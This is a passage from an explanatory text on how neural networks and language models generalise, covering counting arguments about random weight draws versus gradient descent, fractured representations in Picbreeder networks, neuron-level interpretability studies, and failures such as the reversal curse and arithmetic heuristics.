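A counting argument explains why large networks might have this bias. Take a network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit has 10 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the network has 220 weights. Suppose two hidden units are enough to compute the right answers. A random draw gives the right answers if the 22 weights of those two units have the right values and the other 18 outgoing weights are zero. The remaining 180 weights can have any values, because a unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the output. The chance of drawing such a network is therefore at least 3⁻⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. The chance of drawing a function that needs an exact value for every weight is about 3⁻¹⁸¹, even if the units can be in any order.

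A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, of fitting 500 random training examples. So on average, draws that fit the data but are wrong at least 10% of the time are about 6,000 times rarer than draws that give the right answers. Almost every network that fits the data will therefore generalise, although nothing in the procedure explicitly selects for simplicity.

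Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for weights with a fixed list of possible values. Real weights vary continuously, so the chance that one is exactly zero is nil and the count no longer works. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this by showing that all the weights can vary a little around a good setting without changing the output much. They studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If a network of width w and depth d can compute the right answers, a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most roughly

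wdWD / n

where n is the number of training examples. This leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the error scales rather than its actual size. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The amount of data needed therefore depends partly on the smallest network that explains the data, and grows more slowly than the number of weights. The result also extends to data in which an adversary has changed some of the labels, even though the network must fit the wrong labels too.

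But the formula still depends on the width of the large network. With 3 million examples, the expression is 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and reaches 1 at a width of 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't compare random drawing with gradient descent, which might need much less data.

### What gradient descent adds

Researchers can make that comparison only on tiny problems, because a classifier that guesses at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 yes-or-no labels right, and each further label halves the chance. When Peleg and Hein repeated the work of Chiang and colleagues in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), they therefore used as few as 16 training images. In one test, they collected 2,000 small image networks from each method, all of which correctly told handwritten zeros from sevens in the 16 training images.

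With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random drawing averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%. Random drawing stayed about the same, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest in a ReLU network.

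The size of the weights matters for SGD because of how the loss behaves once an answer is right. Let z be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The strength of the gradient is

1 / (1 + e^z)

which is 0.475 when z is 0.1 but only 0.00005 when z is 10. Large starting weights give large scores, so training practically stops as soon as the network gets the examples right, even if the boundary between its two answers passes close to some of them. Smaller weights let SGD go on moving the boundary away from the examples. Chiang and colleagues had thus compared random drawing with SGD that had barely finished its work.

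Still, random drawing got 82.8% right, where guessing would get about 50%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the architecture and the 16 images rather than from gradient descent. But SGD found solutions that random drawing rarely reaches. This contradicts the strong version of the volume hypothesis, which says that the best solutions also take up most of the space.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. SGD did better in wider networks, while random drawing did about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Both methods did worse in the deeper networks they tested, and Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture.

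Alexander and colleagues proved that gradient descent is sometimes necessary. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a program reconstructs a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure. In a table of rank 1, for example, every row is a multiple of every other row, so if the first row is 2, 4 and the second begins with 3, the missing number must be 6. The program represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, which works like a neural network with a layer for each matrix.

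As the matrices become wider, random drawing gets worse, until it does no better than a single draw that ignores the measurements. With two matrices, each entry of their product is a sum of many independent random terms. When the matrices are very wide, the entries behave almost like independent random numbers, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent from small starting weights does well on the same problem. It learns the strongest patterns first, as the linear network did when it learned "animal" before "canary", so it tends to find tables with few patterns.

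Depth has the opposite effect. With linear layers and suitably scaled random weights, random drawing improves as matrices are added, until it reconstructs the table perfectly. A likely reason is that small differences multiply. If each of 50 layers stretches one direction 10% more than another, the first ends up stretched about 117 times as much as the second, so very few patterns dominate a product of many random matrices.

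In both studies, random drawing does not benefit from width, but the results on depth conflict. The tasks are very different, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that other factors may have affected the depth results for image networks. Their theorem on width does not cover ReLU units, so it doesn't conflict with Madhow and Wang's guarantee, which in any case weakens as networks get wider.

Language models are both wide and deep, and nobody can sample them at random until one fits even a page of text, so we can't run the direct test on grammar. The results do help with another question. Transformers tracked five generators separately instead of jointly, and that tendency had to come from the architecture or from gradient descent. The results show that both contribute in small networks.

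### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these tests measure answers to new examples. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still compute it differently, which matters if someone later changes them or trains them further.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found an example on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A separate small network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by changing the weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding units or connections.

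One of the pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that produces it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers from random weights, using SGD to match the skull pixel by pixel, and its picture looks identical to the original.

The inputs are only positions, so each hidden unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and continues through the later ones. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden units show irregular patches that hardly resemble a skull, and symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers.

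Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, this could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the SGD network, it distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

A much smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has to output the distance from the centre line, |x|. It could do this in two ways:

shared: c × |x|, with c = 1

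separate: a × max(x, 0) + b × max(−x, 0), with a = b = 1

The shared and separate versions give the same output for every x. If we raise c to 1.2 in the shared version, the output rises to 1.2 at both x = 1 and x = −1. If we raise a to 1.2 in the separate version, the output rises to 1.2 at x = 1 but stays at 1 at x = −1. Similarly, if we train further on examples from the right side only, the shared version applies what it learns to the left side too, while the separate version has to learn it again there.

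Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the SGD network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as the two sides of a face. "Entangled" means mechanisms for unrelated things affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism that doesn't interfere with the others.

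The team checked whether the disorder appeared only when they viewed hidden units one at a time, but it remained when they combined units by principal component analysis. When they varied many weights at once in random directions, the SGD skull still became distorted, while the bred skull kept changing sensibly. The contrast also appeared with other Picbreeder images and with ReLU units. The team chose which weight changes to print, but tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set.

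### Was it evolution that made the difference?

The skull experiment changed several things at once, so we can't conclude from it that evolution finds better representations than gradient descent. People chose which networks to breed, and people like symmetrical pictures. The bred network's symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps in its ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. A user who keeps a symmetrical shape because it looks promising is selecting for something that pixel-by-pixel training never rewards.

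The breeding also had no fixed target. If an egg began to look like a teapot, a user could pursue the teapot instead. The SGD network had to copy a skull, while the bred network drew one without ever having to match it. The bred network also began small and gained units gradually, while the SGD network had its full size from the start.

In 2011, Woolley and Stanley separated some of these causes by using NEAT to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder images, with no people choosing parents. These networks had more units and connections than the originals. Extra size is only a hint of fracture, but it arose under an evolutionary algorithm that added structure gradually, as Picbreeder's did. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect evolution towards a single fixed target to cause fracture too, and suspect that open-ended search matters more than the choice between NEAT and SGD.

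They also stress that the order of learning matters. A network that learns symmetry first can draw both eyes with one mechanism, whereas one that learns each side separately ends up with two mechanisms for the same job. Once both work, merging them does little to reduce the loss. Language models are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they might develop rough arithmetic just for calculus before their general arithmetic is good enough to use.

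Chatterjee's account of shared gradients suggests why SGD might miss the symmetry. Changes shared by several examples grow fastest when the network already treats those examples as similar. A network with random weights doesn't treat mirror-image pixels that way, so improving one side may do little for the other. By contrast, the canary and the salmon in the linear network shared properties in the training table, which made their representations more similar.

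The skull is also an unusual learning problem because the network trains on every pixel of one picture. It never has to handle an input it wasn't trained on, so a general rule gives it no advantage. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network on many skulls might eventually lead it to a common representation of their symmetry, but they did not test this.

### Getting tidier networks from gradient descent

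Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new weights and trained it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Some hidden units became symmetrical, but the effect depended on the training settings, and the network never became as orderly as the original.

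They then looked for suitable wiring without copying it from a bred network. They trained an ordinary network and compared the activity of the units in each layer. They removed one unit at random from any very similar pair, trained the remaining network further, and repeated the process. For the skull, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving units showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Standard methods of removing weights did not produce this improvement at a comparable size, so having few weights is not enough by itself to produce it.

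Depth mattered just as much. The skull came out best with 12 layers, and the orderly patterns disappeared with 11 or 13. The best depth varied by picture and tended to be greater for pictures that compress poorly, but compressibility was only a rough guide, and the team still had to search for the right depth.

Their numerical scores are harder to interpret than the pictures. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and had a vision-language model compare the result with the original. According to the main text, a weight counts in the network's favour if the object stays recognisable, but in the appendix they prompt the model to judge whether the content has changed in a meaningful way. A weight that does nothing would pass the first test but fail the second, so it is unclear what a high score means. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero on all three Picbreeder images,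 while the new method always scored above zero and did better with a stronger optimiser.

Do and colleagues explain the narrow range with another argument about volume. They consider a target made of P simple parts and a network with L layers of width W, and ask what share of the fitting weight settings computes each part separately. Their appendix derives the limit

share ≤ W! / [(W − P)! × W^(PL)]

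For three parts, they predict that the best network has two layers of width 6. The limit is then 120/46,656, or 0.26%. Doubling the width lowers it to 0.04%. The formula supports the idea that tidy solutions become rarer as networks grow, but it contradicts their claim that at the best size practically every solution is tidy, leaving training no alternative. The paper also includes a second version of the formula that gives much higher values. Their experiments are more useful than the formula. On a small task that combines three striped patterns, training led to tidy solutions most often at about the predicted width.

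One result suggests that more data alone won't fix the problem. When the team trained a single network to draw the skull, a butterfly and an apple, the tidy structure disappeared, even with the same method of removing units. Training on three unrelated pictures is only a limited test of whether many skulls would help, but a language model also has to learn unrelated things together.

Sheppard and colleagues kept the same wiring but changed what training rewards. They added a second network, an autoencoder, that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity. The first network trains both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct. This training favours regular patterns because they are easier to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced hidden units that followed its shape more closely, with nearly the same output.

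They also tested the method on grokking, using the division problems described earlier. With weight decay alone, the transformer took a median of about 79,000 steps to generalise over eight runs. Adding the autoencoder reduced the median to about 6,400 steps, making it about 12 times faster. Without weight decay, adding the autoencoder made the transformer generalise more than 100 times faster. These figures count only the transformer's steps, not the extra computation needed to train the autoencoder.

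The result measures success on new problems, which makes it more informative than a tidy picture. It also shows that people don't have to choose the parents, and that gradient descent with a fixed goal can be pushed towards regular representations. But modular arithmetic has an exact regular structure, which the autoencoder can help the transformer find. Language has many exceptions, such as irregular verbs, and a strong preference for regular activity could make them harder to learn.

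### Are language models fractured inside?

No one has repeated the skull comparison with a language model. That would require a second model that predicts text equally well but comes from an open-ended search. The language model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved from random weights predicts text far too poorly. The work by Do and colleagues covers only small image networks, and Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work.

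Kumar and colleagues give examples from models' behaviour. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in three out of three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three. An image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues call the counting error clear evidence of fracture, which is too strong, because GPT-3 might have used the same mechanism for addition both times and made the mistake while reading the numbers or writing the answer. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because it may have a single mechanism for adding or separate ones that are all good enough.

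They also cite research on Claude's internal workings, which found that it added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. This is firmer evidence that a model's arithmetic can differ from the method taught in school. But it would be evidence of fracture only if the model used different estimates for, say, chickens and pencils.

Entanglement can be seen more directly in individual neurons. Early studies found many neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fracture and entanglement are likely to produce such neurons.

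*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons don't mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

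Cammarata also retrained an old image network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. The retrained network had the same size and training data but some standard improvements to the architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but their neurons were broader. They had one neuron for all cars, for example, while larger versions had several for different kinds of car. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single job.

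Other studies support parts of the argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or clearly dominant role, though some are truly mixed. A written description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages it responds to from unrelated text with 95% accuracy.

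Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the model's expert layers, which are feedforward blocks that the model uses only for some tokens. The loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction in a large model may therefore require describing a great many neurons, even if each has a clear meaning.

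Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split the model's activity into simpler features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control which verb form the model produced.

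All of these methods can produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also give plausible accounts of networks with random weights. Predicting a neuron's activity on new text is a stronger test than labelling the neuron from examples, but it is still worth comparing the results with those from an untrained network.

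If most neurons have one main job, that is evidence against widespread entanglement, at least of the kind visible in single neurons, but not against fracture. A model could have one neuron that helps to count pencils and another that helps to count chickens. Both would be easy to interpret, even though the model had learned counting separately for each object. When Cammarata's larger image networks replace one car neuron with several, the extra neurons could reflect useful detail or needless repetition, and we can't determine which by labelling each neuron.

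Shone and Dunlap found signs that unrelated facts can share a neuron and that a single fact can be spread across many. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one neuron contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and these mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This could mean that the model stores several copies of the fact or that it combines several clues.

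To test for fracture, researchers need to find the mechanism that produces a behavior in one context and check whether it also produces that behavior in another. The subject-verb agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B also works when a clause follows the subject, so the model reuses much of one mechanism across different structures. The circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb, so if the model still makes the verb agree there, it must rely on other parts.

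## Why do learned abstractions fail outside the training data?

Dalla Riva uses the theorem about excess loss to predict where learned abstractions will fail. A model under pressure to stay simple should drop distinctions that rarely improve its predictions. Even a model with the lowest possible loss on its training text can merge situations whose differences matter when the model is used.

### Distinctions that cost more than they save

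To represent the pressure for simplicity, Dalla Riva adds a price for the information in a model's code:

total cost = best loss + β × entropy of the code

The entropy is the average number of bits it takes to specify which code applies, and β is the price per bit. Splitting one code into two lowers the total cost only if

average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two parts > β × h(λ)

Here λ is the share of cases in one part, and h(λ) is the entropy of the split, which is 1 bit for two equal parts. In the earlier example, tracking whether the subject is singular or plural saved 0.0106 bits per token, so that distinction is worth keeping for any β below 0.0106. A distinction that matters only once in a million tokens is worth keeping only if β is below 0.00000053, so it disappears much sooner as β rises.

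Dalla Riva checked the rule by exact calculation, using translations of Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* into several languages. The "situation" was the language of the text, and the calculation found the best way to group the languages as β rose. Every merger happened where the rule predicted, except one for the *Manifesto*. The result confirms the arithmetic, but it involved no trained network, and Dalla Riva does not claim that gradient descent minimises this particular cost function.

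The prediction about new uses follows more directly from the theorem. If two situations always have the same continuations in the training text, the simplest optimal model gives them one code. Suppose each situation makes up 5% of cases in later use, and their next-token distributions there differ by 0.531 bits. The model's average loss in that use must then be at least 0.1 × 0.531 = 0.053 bits above the minimum. Models that do equally well on the training text may also make different predictions in the new contexts, because that text did not determine what to predict there.

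To test this, Dalla Riva trained small transformers on English, French and German. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in a script that nobody has deciphered. Disagreement between the models rose in the same order. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that merged distinctions were the cause, because any predictor does worse on unfamiliar text.

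Dalla Riva trained small transformers on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and varied the share of training code that kept its brackets. Nobody labelled any code as valid or invalid. Each model's score was how much lower its loss was on valid code than on the same code with shuffled brackets. The score was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when 10% of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did.

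Dalla Riva argues that post-training can restore a weak distinction in the same way, once the new material exceeds a certain share of the mixture:

share needed = (ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

The original text separates the two situations with strength s₀, the new material separates them with strength s₁, and ε is the weakest separation the model registers. If s₀ = 0.001, s₁ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the new material must make up about 9% of the total. The bracket experiment supports the claim about data, but it mixed the bracketed code into ordinary training instead of adding it in a second stage. In a companion experiment that stood in for post-training, Dalla Riva added labels stating whether the brackets balanced. Models learned to predict the labels, but the training text in that experiment contained the answer.

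### Facts learned in one direction

Even a strong training signal can teach a relation in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each test group had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always appeared with the name first, and others with the description first. The team then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

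| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested on the fact in reverse, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A larger dataset did not help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both orders. Yet models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they are capable of the inference.

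Bayes' rule shows why the forward direction is not enough:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / sum of the same product over all names

Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" rewards a network for predicting the description from the name, but not the name from the description. A network that has learned only to predict descriptions from names would have to evaluate every name it knows to find the one that fits a given description.

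GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It named the parents of celebrities 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so the gap on those pairs is wider, 100% against 33%. Training to protect people's privacy could have affected its answers, though Llama models without such training had the same difficulty.

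More text does not automatically solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) greatly improved reverse answers by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that the failure comes from word order, not from misunderstanding inverse relations, and that it nearly disappears when the data contain both orders. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026) raised a billion-weight model's score on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50% by changing the recipe for its training data. The architecture therefore allows reversal, but ordinary training puts little pressure on models to learn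 it.

### Answers that are improbable as text

Rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every message, but *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that language models do better on such tasks when the correct answer is probable text.

Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how this can happen. Suppose a message begins "We decided to" and ends with the coded word "fgnt", which decodes to "stag". For a model that decodes imperfectly, the letters might favour "stag" over "stay" by 20 to 1. But if "stay" is 100 times as likely as "stag" after "We decided to", the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "stay", and the model gives the wrong word a probability of 83%. If both words were equally likely in that context, the model would give "stag" a probability of 95%.

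Relying on context in this way is sensible for ordinary prediction, where an odd word is often a typing error. A model that applied the cipher exactly would not need context, because the letters alone would determine the answer. Higher accuracy on more probable answers therefore suggests that the model has learned an approximate rule rather than none. *Embers of Autoregression* similarly calls it remarkable that systems built to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all.

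### Many partial rules in place of one

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns and raise the scores of answers that fit them. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of results from 4 to 6 and results that match the digit pattern "005". The right answer can get the highest total score because it fits the most patterns, even though no single neuron does the sum.

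One plausible reason such a collection forms is that each partial rule lowers the loss by itself, so gradient descent can learn the rules one at a time. Suppose a model has to complete "47 + 28 =" and starts with 200 equally likely answers. A rule that places the answer in the seventies leaves 10 candidates and lowers the loss by 4.3 bits. A rule that the answer ends in 5 leaves 20 candidates and lowers the loss by 3.3 bits. Together, the two rules leave one candidate, 75. A general procedure for carrying digits may help little until all its steps work.

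The collection of rules fails on sums it doesn't cover. Adding 1 to 4,999,999 changes all seven digits, and a rule about the answer's size or last digit can't produce the others. The small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 had no such gaps, because its rotations worked for every pair of numbers. But it trained on one operation with 113 numbers, and a compact circuit could use the exact structure of that task.

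Writing out the steps can hide the fact that a model has learned only partial rules for addition. A model that adds one column at a time and writes down each carry turns a long sum into many short ones, which its partial rules may already cover. It could then add much longer numbers correctly without any change to the neurons that do the arithmetic.

### A template that predicts the topic

In the experiments on forming questions, ambiguous training sentences allowed networks to learn the wrong rule. Real text can contain the same ambiguity between a question's content and its grammatical form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes language models that learn correlations between grammatical templates and subject areas, and answer based on the template instead of the content.

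Suppose that 95% of the training questions of the form "Where is X located?" are about cities and have a country as the answer. A model that has learned to answer this template with a country will usually give the right type of answer, but it will also name a country when asked where the pancreas is located.

Such a shortcut can slow the learning of the real rule. If the template alone brings the probability of the correct answer to 0.95, the gradient at that answer's score is only −0.05, a tenth of what it would be at a probability of 0.5. Examples that contradict the template still produce large gradients, but they are rare. Researchers can't detect the shortcut from accuracy on new questions from the same source, because the template predicts the topic there too. They have to separate the two cues, for instance by keeping the template and changing the subject.

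### The dispute over o3

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim of failure in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and concluded that it relies on statistics of word order and does not grasp hierarchical structure. The title of an earlier version named o3 instead of ChatGPT, although they tested a small model related to o3.

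The model handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. When the team replaced "dog" with the invented word "glart" and added an extra noun at the end, the model wrongly accepted the result as grammatical. It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When the team asked for an ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote a strange but grammatical one.

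On a list of 16 sentences, the model rejected all 11 that the team considered ungrammatical, but it also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, including "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize. On another list, it put only one of ten borderline sentences in the "partially acceptable" group. Running the prompts three more times gave similar results.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, that they did not test people on the same prompts, and that problems with drawing may explain the faulty syntax trees. The lack of a human comparison is serious because some of the sentences are known to fool people. For example, "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means.

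Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects that using a language does not require being able to describe it. Lupyan's five-year-old speaks well but cannot draw a syntax tree. Lupyan also notes that pretrained models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, although the probabilities they assign distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning on a small set of instructions, they can judge grammaticality explicitly, even if the set contains no grammar judgements. A model can therefore fail an explicit test of a distinction it already uses in prediction, which fits the weak agreement Song and colleagues found between models' stated and direct preferences.

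Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, add that the "glart" question is unclear even to linguists because it leaves open whether the new verb takes an object. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the question, and it gave the intended answer and pointed out this ambiguity. Their sentence is one word shorter than the original, so this is not an exact replication, and they caution against relying on single prompts.

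Other tests suggest that newer models are better at explicit analysis. Pohl, writing for UC Berkeley, describes a study in which Gašper Beguš and colleagues asked several versions of ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, diagrammed them far better than the rest. In a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, GPT-5 correctly diagrammed both readings of an ambiguous sentence. In Lupyan's informal test, GPT-5 was as good as adults at writing grammatical sentences without meaning, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins".

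The mistakes of o3-mini-high show that it could not reliably apply grammatical distinctions on request. It may still have represented sentence structure internally, since the study did not examine its internal activity or the probabilities it gave to sentences. For the same reason, correct syntax trees from a newer model do not prove that it uses such trees when it writes.

### What scale and reasoning have repaired

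For factual knowledge, researchers can separate what a model has stored from what it can retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

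Scale has largely solved the storage problem on this test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The definition is strict, since a fact counts as unknown if a model fails any one of the four questions.

The models struggled more with reverse questions than with direct ones, so the reversal problem has not disappeared. This result cannot be compared directly with GPT-3's near-zero scores, because Berglund and colleagues knew that their invented facts had appeared in only one order, whereas a fact from Wikipedia may appear elsewhere in the other order.

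Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list. Bayes' rule could explain this, since a model choosing among four options needs only four forward comparisons. Reasoning may help in a similar way. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model could list likely bands, recall where each one started, and correctly answer Oasis without having learned the reverse association.

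Models also have more trouble recalling rare facts. The largest models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25%. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. The difficulty with rare facts resembles the effect of answer probability on ciphers, although a rare fact is not the same as an improbable sentence.

Reasoning cannot fix some failures that more training data can. Dalla Riva proves that if a model with fixed weights makes the same predictions for two situations in every context, no prompt can make it distinguish them. Writing out intermediate steps can only make better use of distinctions that the weights already support. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that reasoning does not guarantee that a model can retrieve a fact in reverse. The transformers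 trained without brackets needed different training text rather than longer reasoning.

### One fact, two entries

A model that learns to answer in both directions may have learned two associations instead of one relation. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for this difference inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. The training data showed many facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on the test facts in reverse.

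Two other kinds of training worked better. One was masked training, as in BERT, and the other trained next-token models on a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence. A reverse question about "Daphne Barrington is the director" asks for the name, so the team repeated the training without ever hiding the name.

| Facts | Masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either model, name never hidden |
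|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that the models did not derive the reverse answer from the forward fact. They needed training in which they had to predict the name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity just before they answered each question. If both directions drew on one representation, the activity for a fact and its reverse should be closer together than the activity for unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the two remained far apart. They could still be connected by a consistent shift, just as the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman". To test this, the team subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from that for the forward fact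 and trained a linear probe to recognise these differences. In the next-token models, the probe could not distinguish them from differences between unrelated facts. In the masked models, it mostly confused them with differences between facts about the same person or thing.

The evidence suggests separate entries but does not prove them. Coda-Forno and colleagues say that a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection. They also measured activity where the model predicts its answer, and the two questions have different answers, so they could have missed a shared representation at an earlier word.

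Separate entries matter when someone corrects a fact, because an edit can change a model's forward answer without changing its reverse answer (*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in arbitrary missing words, are inherently less biased towards one direction, but they can also fail in reverse. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, a model may give the new name when asked about the child but still connect the old mother with that child.
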